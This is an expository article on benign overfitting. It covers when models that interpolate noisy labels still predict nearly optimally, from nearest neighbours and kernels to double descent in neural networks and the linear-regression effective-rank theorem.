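# Benign overfitting beyond linear models: can neural networks fit noisy data and still predict almost optimally?

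## What it means for a model to fit noise and still predict well

Benign overfitting occurs when a model reproduces every label in a noisy training set, including the wrong ones, and still predicts new cases almost as well as any model could. Bartlett, Long and colleagues named it in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019; journal version 2020) and worked out when it happens in linear regression. Researchers had first noticed it in neural networks, where the theory is harder and so far incomplete.

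### Noise and the error nobody can avoid

A learning method starts from n training examples, each pairing an input x with a label y. The input is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. The label is a number in regression and a category in classification. When there are two categories, they are usually written as +1 and −1. The method uses these examples to produce a predictor f, a function that takes a new input and returns a guess at its label. The theory assumes that training examples and future cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution.

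Labels contain random error. If an annotator sorting photographs into cats and dogs presses the wrong key one time in ten, the flip rate η is 0.1. For regression, the standard model is y = g(x) + noise, where g is the true relation and the noise has mean zero and variance σ².

Noise sets a lower limit on the expected error of any predictor, called the best achievable error. Even someone who could tell every cat from every dog would disagree with the annotator on a tenth of new photographs, because the photographs don't show which labels are mistakes. The excess risk of a predictor is its expected error on new data minus the best achievable error. In regression with squared error, the best achievable error is σ², and the excess risk is the average of (f(x) − g(x))², the squared distance between the prediction and the true relation.

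Classification papers often report a different quantity, the clean test error e: the share of new inputs on which f disagrees with the true, unflipped label. When flips strike at random, converting between the two takes one line. The predictor disagrees with a recorded label either because it is wrong and the label is right, with probability e(1 − η), or because it is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − e)η. Adding these gives

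error against noisy labels = η + (1 − 2η)e.

The excess risk is therefore (1 − 2η)e, so for any η below one half it goes to zero if and only if the clean test error e does.

A predictor interpolates if it fits every training label exactly. For a classifier, this means assigning every training example to its labeled category, even if the label is wrong. With 10,000 training photographs and η = 0.1, an interpolating classifier therefore misclassifies about 1,000 of them.

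### Why statisticians expected harm

The classroom illustration of overfitting uses polynomials. In *Generalization*, a set of lecture slides from Boston University, Gardos (2026) fits polynomials of rising degree to the same points. Training error falls with each added degree and eventually reaches zero. Error on fresh data is lowest for the cubic, and the ninth-degree curve appears to predict new data poorly. The noise on one example carries no information about the next, so a curve that bends to reach every noisy point will be off wherever it bends to fit the noise.

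Classical theory turned this into a trade-off between fit and complexity. Bartlett and colleagues note that the trade-off appeared whether complexity meant the number of parameters, the number of neighbours in an average or the width of a smoothing window. They quote a textbook that describes interpolating fits as "unlikely to predict future data well at all". This expectation also affected how people use the word "overfitting". Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) observe in *Deep learning* that many people take it to mean both a fit that is too close and the bad predictions that follow from it. The paper uses only the first, literal meaning, since "benign overfitting" would otherwise be a contradiction in terms.

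The classical argument does not establish how much fitting noise harms predictions on new inputs. An interpolating predictor must be wrong at training inputs with wrong labels, but new inputs may differ from those. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, tested a predictor that stores all 4,096 training examples in a table. Each input has one informative feature with eight possible values and sixteen binary features unrelated to the label. Noise flips 20% of labels for half of the informative values and 10% for the rest, so the best achievable error is 15%. If a new input exactly matches a stored one, the predictor returns the stored label, right or wrong. Otherwise it takes a majority vote among the training examples with the same informative value. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so fewer than 1% of new inputs match exactly, and the excess risk was 0.001.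 A decision tree grown to full depth fitted the training labels just as closely but had an excess risk of 0.131.

The table is contrived, since its designer separated memory from prediction by hand. Ordinary training methods are harder cases because nobody builds in that separation. Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear and Nonlinear Settings*, describes the hoped-for result of such training as a sum, f = f₀ + Δ, where f₀ is a simple component useful for prediction and Δ is a spiky correction that fits the noisy labels and adds almost nothing to the error on new inputs. Linear regression allows this split under the right conditions. Bartlett listed the deep network case as an open question.

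### Three outcomes as the data grows

Failing to be benign can mean quite different things. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sorted learning methods by what happens to their error as n goes to infinity:

| Overfitting | Regression | Classification, two balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Excess risk tends to zero | Excess risk tends to zero |
| Tempered | Excess risk settles at a positive, finite value | Error settles above the best achievable and below 1/2 |
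| Catastrophic | Error grows without bound | Error tends to 1/2, the same as tossing a coin |

With K balanced classes, 1 − 1/K replaces 1/2. Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting can all occur on data with a single input feature. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines is tempered, and fitting one high-degree polynomial through all of them is catastrophic. A weighted average of the labels is benign if the weights become infinite in a suitable way at each training input, because the curve then stays near the local average except for a very narrow spike at each noisy point. Statisticians call a method consistent if its excess risk tends to zero, so benign overfitting is consistency combined with interpolation.

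The definitions concern limits, so strictly they apply to a sequence of problems, not to a single trained model. They also do not specify what else may change along the sequence. Mallinar and colleagues hold the task and its dimension d fixed while n grows. *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) uses a looser definition, common in this literature, that lets the dimensions, the signal and the noise level all vary with n. Some authors also call overfitting "harmful" when the excess risk stays above a positive constant, which includes both the tempered and catastrophic cases.

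### A worked case: the nearest neighbour

The nearest-neighbour rule, one of the oldest classification methods, gives a new input the label of the closest training input. If no two training inputs coincide, the rule interpolates, meaning that it fits its training data perfectly, because each training input is its own nearest neighbour. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra point out in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) that this makes it the prominent exception among classical methods.

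Suppose η = 0.1 and the input alone determines the true category. As n grows with d fixed, the closest training example gets nearer to the new input, until the two almost always share a true category. But the copied label still has a one-in-ten chance of having been flipped, so the clean test error tends to η = 0.1 rather than 0. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016) proved this limit in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* for cases where the true category changes smoothly enough with the input, and bounded the remaining gap by a term that shrinks like 1/n^(1/(d+1)).

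The rule's error is higher when measured against noisy labels, since the new label may have flipped too. The predicted label and the new label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 2η(1 − η). Thomas Cover and Peter Hart found the general form of this limit in 1967 under some conditions on the data. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved for every distribution that the limit holds and is never more than twice the best achievable error. Here the best achievable error is 0.10, so the excess risk is 0.08. The rule is tempered because its error is above the best achievable but below the 0.50 of coin tossing.

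Averaging over neighbours reduces this error. If the three nearest neighbours vote, then in the limit the vote is wrong only if at least two of their labels are flipped. This has probability 0.028, so the clean test error drops from 10% to 2.8%. Gao and colleagues show that the error falls to the best achievable as the number of voters grows, as long as they remain a vanishing share of the data. But the vote no longer interpolates. For large n, a training example with a wrong label is outvoted by its two neighbours 81% of the time. Benign overfitting is hard to achieve because a method has to average almost everywhere and still reproduce each wrong label at its training input.

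### Linear in the inputs, linear in the parameters, or neither

"Linear model" has two meanings, and the difference matters for everything that follows. A model can be linear in its inputs, a weighted sum of the d input numbers:

f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d.

It can be linear in its parameters without being linear in its inputs:

f(x) = a₁ψ₁(x) + … + a_mψ_m(x),

where the features ψ₁, …, ψ_m are fixed functions and training adjusts only the coefficients a. Polynomials belong here. Or it can be nonlinear in its parameters, because training also adjusts numbers inside the functions:

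f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_mφ(w_m·x).

This last formula is a two-layer network. Each of the m hidden neurons has a weight vector w of d numbers, computes the weighted sum w·x, and passes it through a fixed function φ, the activation. The output layer adds up the results with weights a. The usual activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max(γz, z) with γ between 0 and 1, has a small slope γ on the negative side, so negative inputs still affect the neuron's output. Theorists often freeze the output weights a and train only the w's, which leaves the model nonlinear in its trained parameters. Freezing randomly chosen w's and training only the a's gives a random-feature model, which has the same formula but is linear in its trained parameters.

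For a model linear in its parameters, interpolation means solving n linear equations for the coefficients. When there are more coefficients than equations, many solutions exist, and linear algebra gives a closed formula for the one with the smallest norm, called the minimum-norm interpolator. There is generally no such formula for a two-layer network with trained w's, and the interpolating solution it reaches depends on the training procedure.

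That procedure is nearly always some form of gradient descent. It starts from small random weights, computes the direction in weight space in which a measure of training error, the loss, falls fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats. For two-class problems the standard choice is the logistic loss,

L = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))),

where the sum runs over the training examples. A term is small when f(xᵢ) is large and has the same sign as the label. If the sign is wrong, the term is at least log 2. It follows that once L falls below (log 2)/n, every training example sits on the side its label names, and the network interpolates. The loss never quite reaches zero, though, so gradient descent can go on enlarging the weights long after that point.

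### The problem as it stood in 2020

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers models that are linear in their parameters. Their condition for benign overfitting concerns the covariance eigenvalues, which measure how much the data vary along perpendicular directions. Roughly, there must be far more directions of low variance than training examples, so that the noise can spread out among them. The simplest examples have a finite dimension that grows faster than the number of training examples.

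The paper then turns to deep networks. Very wide networks behave almost like models that are linear in their parameters, and their eigenvalues can decay slowly, as the theorem requires. But the proof also assumes that the data are a linear transformation of independent random components, and the features of a wide network are not. The paper also calls that very wide setting "somewhat unrealistic". It conjectures that eigenvalues that stay constant or decay slowly, in a high but finite dimension, may matter for deep networks too, and it describes confirming this by extending its results to deep networks as "an important open problem". In a March 2022 lecture, Bartlett presented a theorem for one kind of two-layer network but still listed deep networks and nonlinear signals as open questions.

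Much depends on whether n or d grows faster. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema et al., 2026) notes that almost all the work on benign overfitting in neural networks requires d to be well above n, and describes fixed d as often more realistic. When an archive grows from ten thousand photographs to ten million, the number of pixels per photograph stays the same. But with d fixed, it can take an enormous amount of data to get close to the limit. In the nearest-neighbour bound with d = 99, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/100), so a million times more data reduces it by about 13%.

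In linear regression on the raw inputs, d is both the number of inputs and the number of parameters, so having more dimensions than examples means having more of both. In a neural network, the two numbers can differ. A two-layer network with ten inputs and a million hidden neurons has eleven million parameters. If it trains on a hundred thousand examples, it has far more parameters than examples, even though it has only ten inputs. We cannot tell from the linear theorem which of the two counts has to be large for overfitting to be benign.

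## What trained networks do when their labels are noisy

Early experiments showed that a neural network can fit wrong labels and still predict fairly well, but not that its error approaches the best achievable as the data grow. Mallinar and colleagues tested for this in 2022, and the error of the standard networks they trained to interpolation did not approach that optimum.

### Fitting labels that mean nothing

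Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. They then trained several standard networks on the random labels without changing any settings. One was a small version of Inception, a convolutional network (it slides small filters across the picture) with about 1.65 million parameters. It learned to give every training photograph its random label, but it classified only 9.78% of new photographs correctly, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted all of them, but it classified 85.75% of new photographs correctly.

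ImageNet is a much larger collection, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A bigger Inception network fitted 95.2% of its random labels, again with settings chosen for the real ones. Random labels took longer to fit than true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and did so faster than they fitted randomly labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because random images lie further apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to give each one its own label.

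Even a simple network can have this capacity. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights that reproduces any labels on any n distinct inputs in d dimensions. They choose a direction along which the inputs have n different positions, z₁ < z₂ < … < zₙ. Neuron j has a threshold bⱼ just below zⱼ and computes max(0, z − bⱼ), where z is an input's position, so it outputs zero on every example before the j-th. They can therefore choose the output weights in order, fitting each label without changing the network's output on earlier examples. The direction uses d numbers, the thresholds n, and the output weights another n.

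The random-label test did real damage to the existing theory. Classical guarantees bound the gap between training and test error by a measure of how flexible the model class is. A common measure is the Rademacher complexity,

E[ max over f of (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. It records how well the class can match random labels. For a class with outputs between −1 and +1 that can match all of them, it equals 1, and the guarantee is empty. Nor can any other measure that ignores the labels do the job. With one network and one training method, the gap was 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the argument in reverse: if the networks were effectively simple, they would have failed to fit the random labels, and the high error would have appeared during training.

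### Why this is not yet benign overfitting

None of these runs can distinguish benign from tempered overfitting by comparing a network's error with the best achievable error. With the original labels, the best achievable error is unknown because nobody knows how much noise CIFAR-10 contains. An error of 14% is not the best possible, since the same network reached 11% when Zhang and colleagues added randomly cropped copies of the photographs. With fully random labels, the best achievable error is 90%, so a network at 90% has no excess risk but is also no better than guessing. The benign and catastrophic cases therefore coincide.

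In the informative runs, which fall between clean and fully random labels, Zhang and colleagues replaced each label, with probability p, by a class drawn at random. At p = 0.5 about 45% of the labels are wrong, but a photograph of a frog is still labelled "frog" 55% of the time and given each other label only 5% of the time. The best predictor and its error on clean test data are therefore the same as without noise. The networks fitted every corrupted training set perfectly, and their test error rose steadily with p towards 90%. So they picked up the remaining signal while memorising the noise, but the noise reduced their accuracy.

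That still doesn't settle the matter, because all these runs used the same 50,000 photographs, and the damage might shrink with more data.

### Kernel machines near the best achievable error

Neural networks are not the only models that behave this way. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, ran similar tests on kernel machines, an older method that predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs:

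f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x).

The kernel K is a fixed function that shrinks with distance, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖²/2w²) or the less smooth Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − z‖/w), where w sets the width. Solving n linear equations gives the coefficients α that reproduce every label. The model is linear in its parameters, and the solution is a minimum-norm interpolator.

On synthetic data, Belkin and colleagues could calculate the best achievable error. In one 50-dimensional data set, the two classes differed only in their first coordinate and overlapped enough that the best classifier errs 15.9% of the time. The interpolating Gaussian kernel machine stayed within five percentage points of the best achievable error, with or without added label noise. In another data set, the classes were far apart, and the kernel machines matched the best achievable error with 1% label noise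 and did slightly worse with 10%. Even with 80% of the labels corrupted, the predictions remained well above chance.

Near-optimal test error is weaker evidence of benign overfitting when label noise is very high than when it is low. The excess risk is the clean test error multiplied by 1 − 2η, so at a flip rate of η = 0.4 it is only a fifth of the clean test error. Even the nearest-neighbour rule, with a clean test error of 40%, then comes within eight points of the best achievable error against noisy labels.

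These experiments also showed that a kernel that fits noise more easily is not necessarily harmed more by it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the Laplacian kernel needed 4 epochs (passes over the training data) to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones, while the Gaussian kernel needed 20 and 873. Yet the two had very similar test errors, with or without added noise. The norm of the solution, a measure of its size, was also a poor guide to accuracy. Adding 1% label noise to the well-separated classes increased the norm more than tenfold but hardly changed accuracy. Belkin and colleagues proved that, on noisy data, the norm of a Gaussian kernel classifier that fits the labels by a fixed margin must grow at least as fast as exp(Bn^(1/d)) for some constant B. Guarantees that depend on a power of the norm therefore become useless as n grows. The only existing theory they could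 point to for interpolating noisy labels was for nearest neighbours.

A kernel machine can also look near-optimal at every practical sample size and still fail in the limit of infinite data. Mallinar and colleagues later calculated that an unregularised Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically in any fixed dimension, but on a sphere of 1,000 dimensions they saw no sign of this with a million training examples.

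### Error that peaks where the model can just fit the data

How much damage interpolation does depends partly on the size of the model. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) varied model size, starting with a random-feature model trained on 10,000 MNIST digits. As they added features, test error fell and then rose, as in the textbook account. It peaked at 10,000 features, the same as the number of training examples, where the model had no predictive ability. Beyond that point, test error fell again and ended lower than its first minimum. They called this curve double descent and the location of its peak the interpolation threshold.

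With as many coefficients as examples, only one solution fits every label. It has to rely even on features that are barely present in the data, which takes enormous coefficients that throw off predictions elsewhere. With more features, many solutions fit the labels, and the minimum-norm rule can choose one with a smaller norm. In a small illustration with ten data points, the norm fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000.

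A two-layer network with all its weights trained gave a similar curve on 4,000 digits. The threshold was about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden neurons, because each of the 4,000 examples imposes ten conditions, one for each output.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern networks and connected it to label noise. They trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, at many widths for up to 4,000 epochs, with 15% or 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong. Test error peaked at the width where the network was just large enough to fit the training set. With clean CIFAR-10 labels the peak flattened into a plateau, but on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the peak appeared without added noise.

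"Deep Double Descent" proposed locating the peak in test error by a training procedure's effective model complexity rather than by parameter count. This complexity is the largest number of training examples the procedure can fit with nearly zero average error, and it increases with longer training or a wider network. If test error peaks when the effective complexity is close to the actual number of training examples, then longer training alone should produce double descent, and it did. With 20% label noise, a large network's test error fell during training, rose as the network approached a perfect fit, and then fell again. More data can also increase test error, because it raises the complexity at which the peak occurs. Some translation models trained on 18,000 sentences did worse than identical ones trained on 4,000.

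Later experiments narrowed the conditions for epochwise double descent, which unfolds over training time. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports evidence of a critical noise level below which it does not occur. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), with 20% label noise, only networks wide enough to interpolate showed it within 4,000 epochs. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, adds that the effect appears without early stopping or regularisation. Rigorous theory covers linear regression, random features and kernels, but there is still no complete account, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

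Double descent shows that, past the interpolation threshold, a bigger interpolating model can beat a smaller one. This is often taken as evidence that large networks overfit benignly, but it only compares models at a fixed sample size n, and test error can level off well above the best achievable error as the models grow.

### Varying the noise and the amount of data together

Mallinar and colleagues flip a share η of the training labels, train until the model interpolates them, and measure the test error on clean labels. They repeat this for many values of η to get a curve, and with larger n to estimate the curve's limit, which they call a noise profile. With two balanced classes and a true class determined by the input, a benign method's profile stays at zero for every η below one half. A catastrophic method's profile jumps to one half as soon as there is any noise, and the nearest-neighbour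 rule's error equals η. The test labels are clean because noisy ones would shrink the measured excess error as η rises, making high-noise results look good.

The main network was a Wide ResNet, a wider relative of ResNet18, trained for 60 epochs without weight decay or other regularisation. The two-class task was to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, leaving out frogs and horses to keep the classes balanced. More label noise led to more error, and the extra error did not go away as n grew. The curves settled between the benign and catastrophic extremes. The same happened with all ten classes, and with SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, where the network had to tell zeros from ones. A single run with a different kind of convolutional network on another image collection, CINIC-10, gave a similar profile.

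Mallinar and colleagues observe that all their classification profiles seem to approach lines of slope one. At that slope, each extra percentage point of flipped labels adds about one point of clean test error, the same rate as for nearest neighbours. An interpolating Wide ResNet recognises animals far better than nearest neighbours does, but by this measure it is about as sensitive to wrong labels. It is still an open theoretical question why the slope should be one.

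A network might err on photographs because the task is hard, so the researchers also tested a task where the correct label was always +1. The inputs were random points on a sphere in 10 dimensions. They flipped a share η of the training labels to −1 and trained a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons until its mean squared training error was at most 0.0001. Predicting +1 everywhere would have given no clean error, and for any η below one half, a simple count of the training labels finds that answer. The interpolating network did not learn to predict +1 everywhere, even with slight noise and large training sets. The largest training sets had 360,000 examples, far more than the 10 input dimensions, so the experiment doesn't contradict the theorems that require more dimensions than examples.

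In these experiments, the networks stayed the same size as n increased, so the number of parameters per example fell. A network that grew with its data might have a different profile. The data sets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues list a large-scale study as future work. They also leave open whether interpolating networks overfit benignly on some other task.

On the SVHN task, the researchers also stopped each Wide ResNet at the epoch that did best on held-out data. The clean test error then approached zero as n grew, even with considerable noise. On MNIST, where the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, a network trained for one epoch had an approximately benign profile, while an identical network trained to interpolation had a tempered one. An early-stopped network doesn't interpolate, so this is not benign overfitting. But the architecture and the data were good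 enough for near-optimal prediction, and fitting the wrong labels later in training made the predictions worse.

### When the network fits the noise

In regression, the training error indicates when that stage begins. The true relation g does not fit the noise, so its average squared error on the training set is about σ². A predictor whose training error is well below σ² must have fit some of the noise in those labels.

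Mallinar and colleagues observed this with another constant function. The inputs lay on a sphere in five dimensions, and every label was 1 plus noise of variance 1, so the best achievable error was also 1. At first, training and test error fell together, and the network soon predicted almost as well as possible. Once training error dropped below 1, test error rose until it settled at a tempered level, with no second descent.

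In classification experiments, researchers can track correct and wrong labels separately because they know which ones they flipped. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, did this after giving 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label. They trained three fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the layer before. The largest, with six hidden layers, learned only the correct labels for its first 100 epochs. Between epochs 100 and 7,000 it also learned the wrong ones, and its test loss rose. After that, with both groups well fitted, test loss fell again until training ended at epoch 100,000. The two smaller networks trained for a million epochs and eventually fitted the wrong labels just as well, but their test loss never fell a second time, so fitting all the noise is not enough to cause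 a second descent.

Kubo and colleagues looked for the cause of the second descent inside the networks. For each class, they averaged the activity of each hidden layer over the correctly labelled images and over the mislabelled ones, then compared the two averages. The averages moved apart during training, most of all in the layers near the output. New images that the larger networks classified correctly resembled the correctly labelled training images, and those they got wrong resembled the mislabelled ones. The researchers propose that one part of the network learns the general pattern while the rest stores the exceptions. This resembles the split of a predictor into a simple component and a spiky correction. The evidence that it causes the second descent is weak, however, because the middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well as the largest but never recovered.

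They call the final state of the large network benign overfitting, but they use the term more loosely, since they compare test loss with its own earlier values rather than with the best achievable error, and they do not vary n. Fully connected networks are also poorly suited to this task. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, such networks classified only about half of new CIFAR-10 images correctly after training on the original labels, so their error is far above the best achievable even without added noise.

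Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, explain mathematically why two-layer networks learn signal before noise. They train both layers, dividing the sum over the m neurons by m and holding every weight vector wⱼ at length one. The labels are y = g(u·x) + noise, where u is a single direction in the input space. The number of training examples n, the input dimension d and the number of neurons m all become large while the ratio α = n/(md) stays fixed. In their main example α is 0.3, or about three parameters per training example.

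This network needs large output weights to fit noise. Let A be the average size of the output weights aⱼ. A theorem Bartlett proved in the 1990s implies that the network's ability to match pure noise is at most LA√(d/n), where L depends on the activation. Interpolating noise of standard deviation σ requires this ability to be at least σ, so A must be at least (σ/L)√(n/d) = (σ/L)√(αm). Wider networks therefore need larger output weights to interpolate.

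Starting from output weights that do not grow with m, training goes through three stages:

- For a time that does not depend on m, the network finds the direction u. Training and test error fall together and the output weights stay small.
- Until a time of order m, training error falls slowly, test error stays roughly level, and the gap between them remains small.
- From a time of order m onwards, the output weights reach the size √m and the network interpolates. Test error rises to that of a kernel method with fixed features.

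Montanari and Urbani call the last stage "feature unlearning", because the network loses the direction it had found. In this setting, a larger network overfits later, which leaves a longer period in which stopping training gives good predictions.

The outcome depends heavily on the initial weights. If the output weights begin at a large enough multiple of √m, the network can interpolate within a time that does not grow with m. It learns roughly the best linear approximation to the signal almost at once. After that, the hidden weights move only at right angles to u, so the network fits the noise and reaches zero training error without changing its test error. However, it never learns the nonlinear part of the signal.

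Most of this analysis is a physics-style approximation that replaces the errors on the training examples with Gaussian random functions with the same averages and correlations. Montanari and Urbani support it with two rigorous results and with training runs on actual networks, which followed the predicted curves closely. But the analysis covers two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs, and it does not show the kind of second descent that Nakkiran and Kubo saw in deep networks on photographs.

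### Whether language models interpolate at all

The image experiments passed over the same data dozens or thousands of times, whereas large language models are often trained on most of their text only once or a few times. During a first pass every example is new to the model, so there is essentially no gap between training and test error, as Montanari and Urbani note. A language model's label is the next word or word fragment, so to interpolate, the model would have to predict every one in its training text with near certainty.

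Studies of memorisation give indirect evidence that language models do not interpolate large data sets. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that the total amount a model memorises levels off near a fixed capacity. Past that point, adding text reduces the amount memorised per example. A model whose training text far exceeds its capacity therefore cannot store all of it, and is closer to an early-stopped network than to an interpolating one.

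Language models memorise more of their training data when they are larger and see it repeatedly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models fit their training data more closely, with the average loss approaching the loss on memorised passages. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes a direct test in which models trained repeatedly on a set of documents. After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion parameters had memorised fewer than 1% of 200 documents exactly. Two models with 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, had memorised 47% and 67%. Models of that size had memorised about 5% of the documents after a single pass. A large model may thus interpolate the documents it sees repeatedly without coming close to interpolating its training text as a whole.

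## How linear regression can absorb noise without losing accuracy

Linear regression is the setting where researchers know most precisely when fitting noise is harmless. The 2020 theorem of Bartlett and colleagues requires far more low-variance directions than training examples, and it also shows how much the noise increases prediction error when there are too few of these directions.

### Where the noise goes

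Suppose the inputs have mean zero and the labels follow y = θ∗·x + noise, with noise variance σ². We can describe each input by its coordinates along the eigenvectors of the input covariance, which are perpendicular. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the i-th coordinate, with λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … . When the input dimension d is larger than the number of training examples n, the minimum-norm interpolator θ̂ is the shortest parameter vector that fits every label. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches θ̂ if it starts from zero, because each step adds a linear combination of training inputs and θ̂ is the only interpolating vector that is such a combination.

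In these coordinates the excess risk of θ̂ is

Σ λᵢ(θ̂ᵢ − θ∗ᵢ)².

An error in a coefficient therefore adds little to the prediction error if the inputs barely vary in that direction. But each such direction also has little effect on the prediction, so it takes many of them together to fit a wrong label.

Let uᵢ be the part of training input xᵢ that lies in N weak directions, each with the same small variance λ. The squared length of uᵢ is about Nλ. Its inner product with the weak part of any other input is typically only about λ√N, because the N random terms in the sum mostly cancel. Adding c·uᵢ/(Nλ) to the parameters therefore raises the prediction at xᵢ by about c but typically changes predictions at other inputs by only about c/√N, which is 1% of c when N is 10,000.

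To fit n noisy labels, the model needs n corrections, each of size about σ. At a new input, the effects of these corrections have random signs and add up to about σ√(n/N). They therefore cause a squared error of about σ²n/N, which is negligible when N is much larger than n.

In the split f = f₀ + Δ that Bartlett described, the strong directions supply the simple component f₀ and the weak directions supply the spiky correction Δ. In a weighted average with infinite weights at the training inputs, the user controls the smooth part separately by choosing how far the average reaches. Linear regression has no such setting. Instead, the data distribution determines which directions predict and which absorb noise, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin explain in *Deep learning*.

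### Effective ranks and the 2020 theorem

Real covariances rarely divide into a few strong directions and many equal weak ones. Bartlett and colleagues therefore count directions in two ways. Let Tₖ = λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + … be the total variance left after removing the k strongest directions. The two effective ranks are

rₖ = Tₖ / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = Tₖ² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

Both effective ranks equal the number of remaining directions when the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, and are smaller otherwise. For example, two remaining directions with variances 1 and 0.01 give rₖ = 1.01 and Rₖ ≈ 1.02, so they count as about one direction. In general, rₖ ≤ Rₖ ≤ rₖ².

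The smaller rank, rₖ, locates the boundary between strong and weak directions. Let k∗ be the first k for which rₖ ≥ bn, where b is a constant that depends only on the tails of the input distribution, and write R∗ for the value of Rₖ at k = k∗. The theorem states that the part of the excess risk due to label noise, the noise cost, is

σ²(k∗/n + n/R∗)

up to constant factors, with matching upper and lower bounds. If k∗ is larger than a fixed fraction of n, or no k qualifies at all, the noise cost is at least a constant multiple of σ².

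The term k∗/n is the usual error from estimating k∗ coefficients from n noisy examples. The term n/R∗ is the error from the spikes, and it generalises the n/N calculated above. For the error due to noise to vanish, the number of strong directions must be small compared with n, and the effective number of weak ones must grow faster than n.

A separate condition protects the signal. The 2020 upper bound on the error in recovering θ∗ is a constant times

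‖θ∗‖² λ₁ √(r₀/n)

when r₀ is smaller than n and n is large. Here r₀ is the total variance of the inputs divided by the largest eigenvalue. If r₀/n tends to zero, this error does too. The condition is close to necessary. Once r₀ exceeds a constant times n log(1 + r₀), there are parameter vectors θ∗ of every length for which the error stays at least a constant fraction of ‖θ∗‖²λ₁.

These requirements are in tension, because absorbing noise takes many weak directions of similar variance, but their combined variance must stay small compared with nλ₁ to preserve the signal.

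The theorem also requires the independent components to have light tails and the average label to be a linear function of the input. The paper leaves the nonlinear case open.

### A worked example

Suppose one direction has variance 1, 10,000 directions have variance 0.001, and there are 100 training examples. The signal lies in the strong direction. Ignoring constants, so that b = 1:

- The total variance is 1 + 10 = 11, so r₀ = 11 and r₀/n = 0.11. Since 11 is below 100, the strong direction does not count as weak.
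- Without the strong direction, r₁ = 10/0.001 = 10,000, which is far above 100. Hence k∗ = 1.
- The weak directions are equal, so R∗ = 10,000.
- The noise cost is σ²(1/100 + 100/10,000) = σ²(0.01 + 0.01).

The model fits all 100 noisy labels exactly, and the noise adds only about 2% to the unavoidable error σ².

*A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli, 2026) uses a sharper approximation that avoids the unknown constants and that earlier researchers had established for Gaussian and similar inputs. It gives each direction a share sᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), the fraction of the true coefficient that the interpolator recovers on average, with κ chosen so that the shares add up to n. Noise then increases the expected prediction error by about σ²S/(n − S), where S is the sum of the squared shares.

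In the example, κ is about 0.1. The strong direction has a share of 0.91 and each of the 10,000 weak directions has a share of about 0.01, for a total of 100. The squares of the weak directions' shares add up to only about 1. Fitting the noise adds 0.018σ² to the prediction error, close to the rough estimate.

Changing the weak directions can break either half of the result:

| Weak directions | r₀/n | k∗/n + n/R∗ | Noise cost, sharper formula | Strong coefficient recovered |
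|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of variance 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.018σ² | 91% |
| 200 of variance 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.51 | 1.0σ² | 99.9% |
| 10,000 of variance 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.010σ² | 9% |

With only 200 weak directions, the model still has twice as many parameters as examples and can fit every label. But each weak direction now has a share of about one half, and the spikes no longer cancel at new inputs. Fitting the noise therefore adds σ² to the error, which doubles it. The model still recovers the signal well, because almost nothing competes with the strong direction.

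In the last row, the weak directions are numerous but too strong. They absorb the noise just as well as before, but they also absorb most of the signal that the strong direction should have explained, so the model recovers only 9% of the true coefficient.

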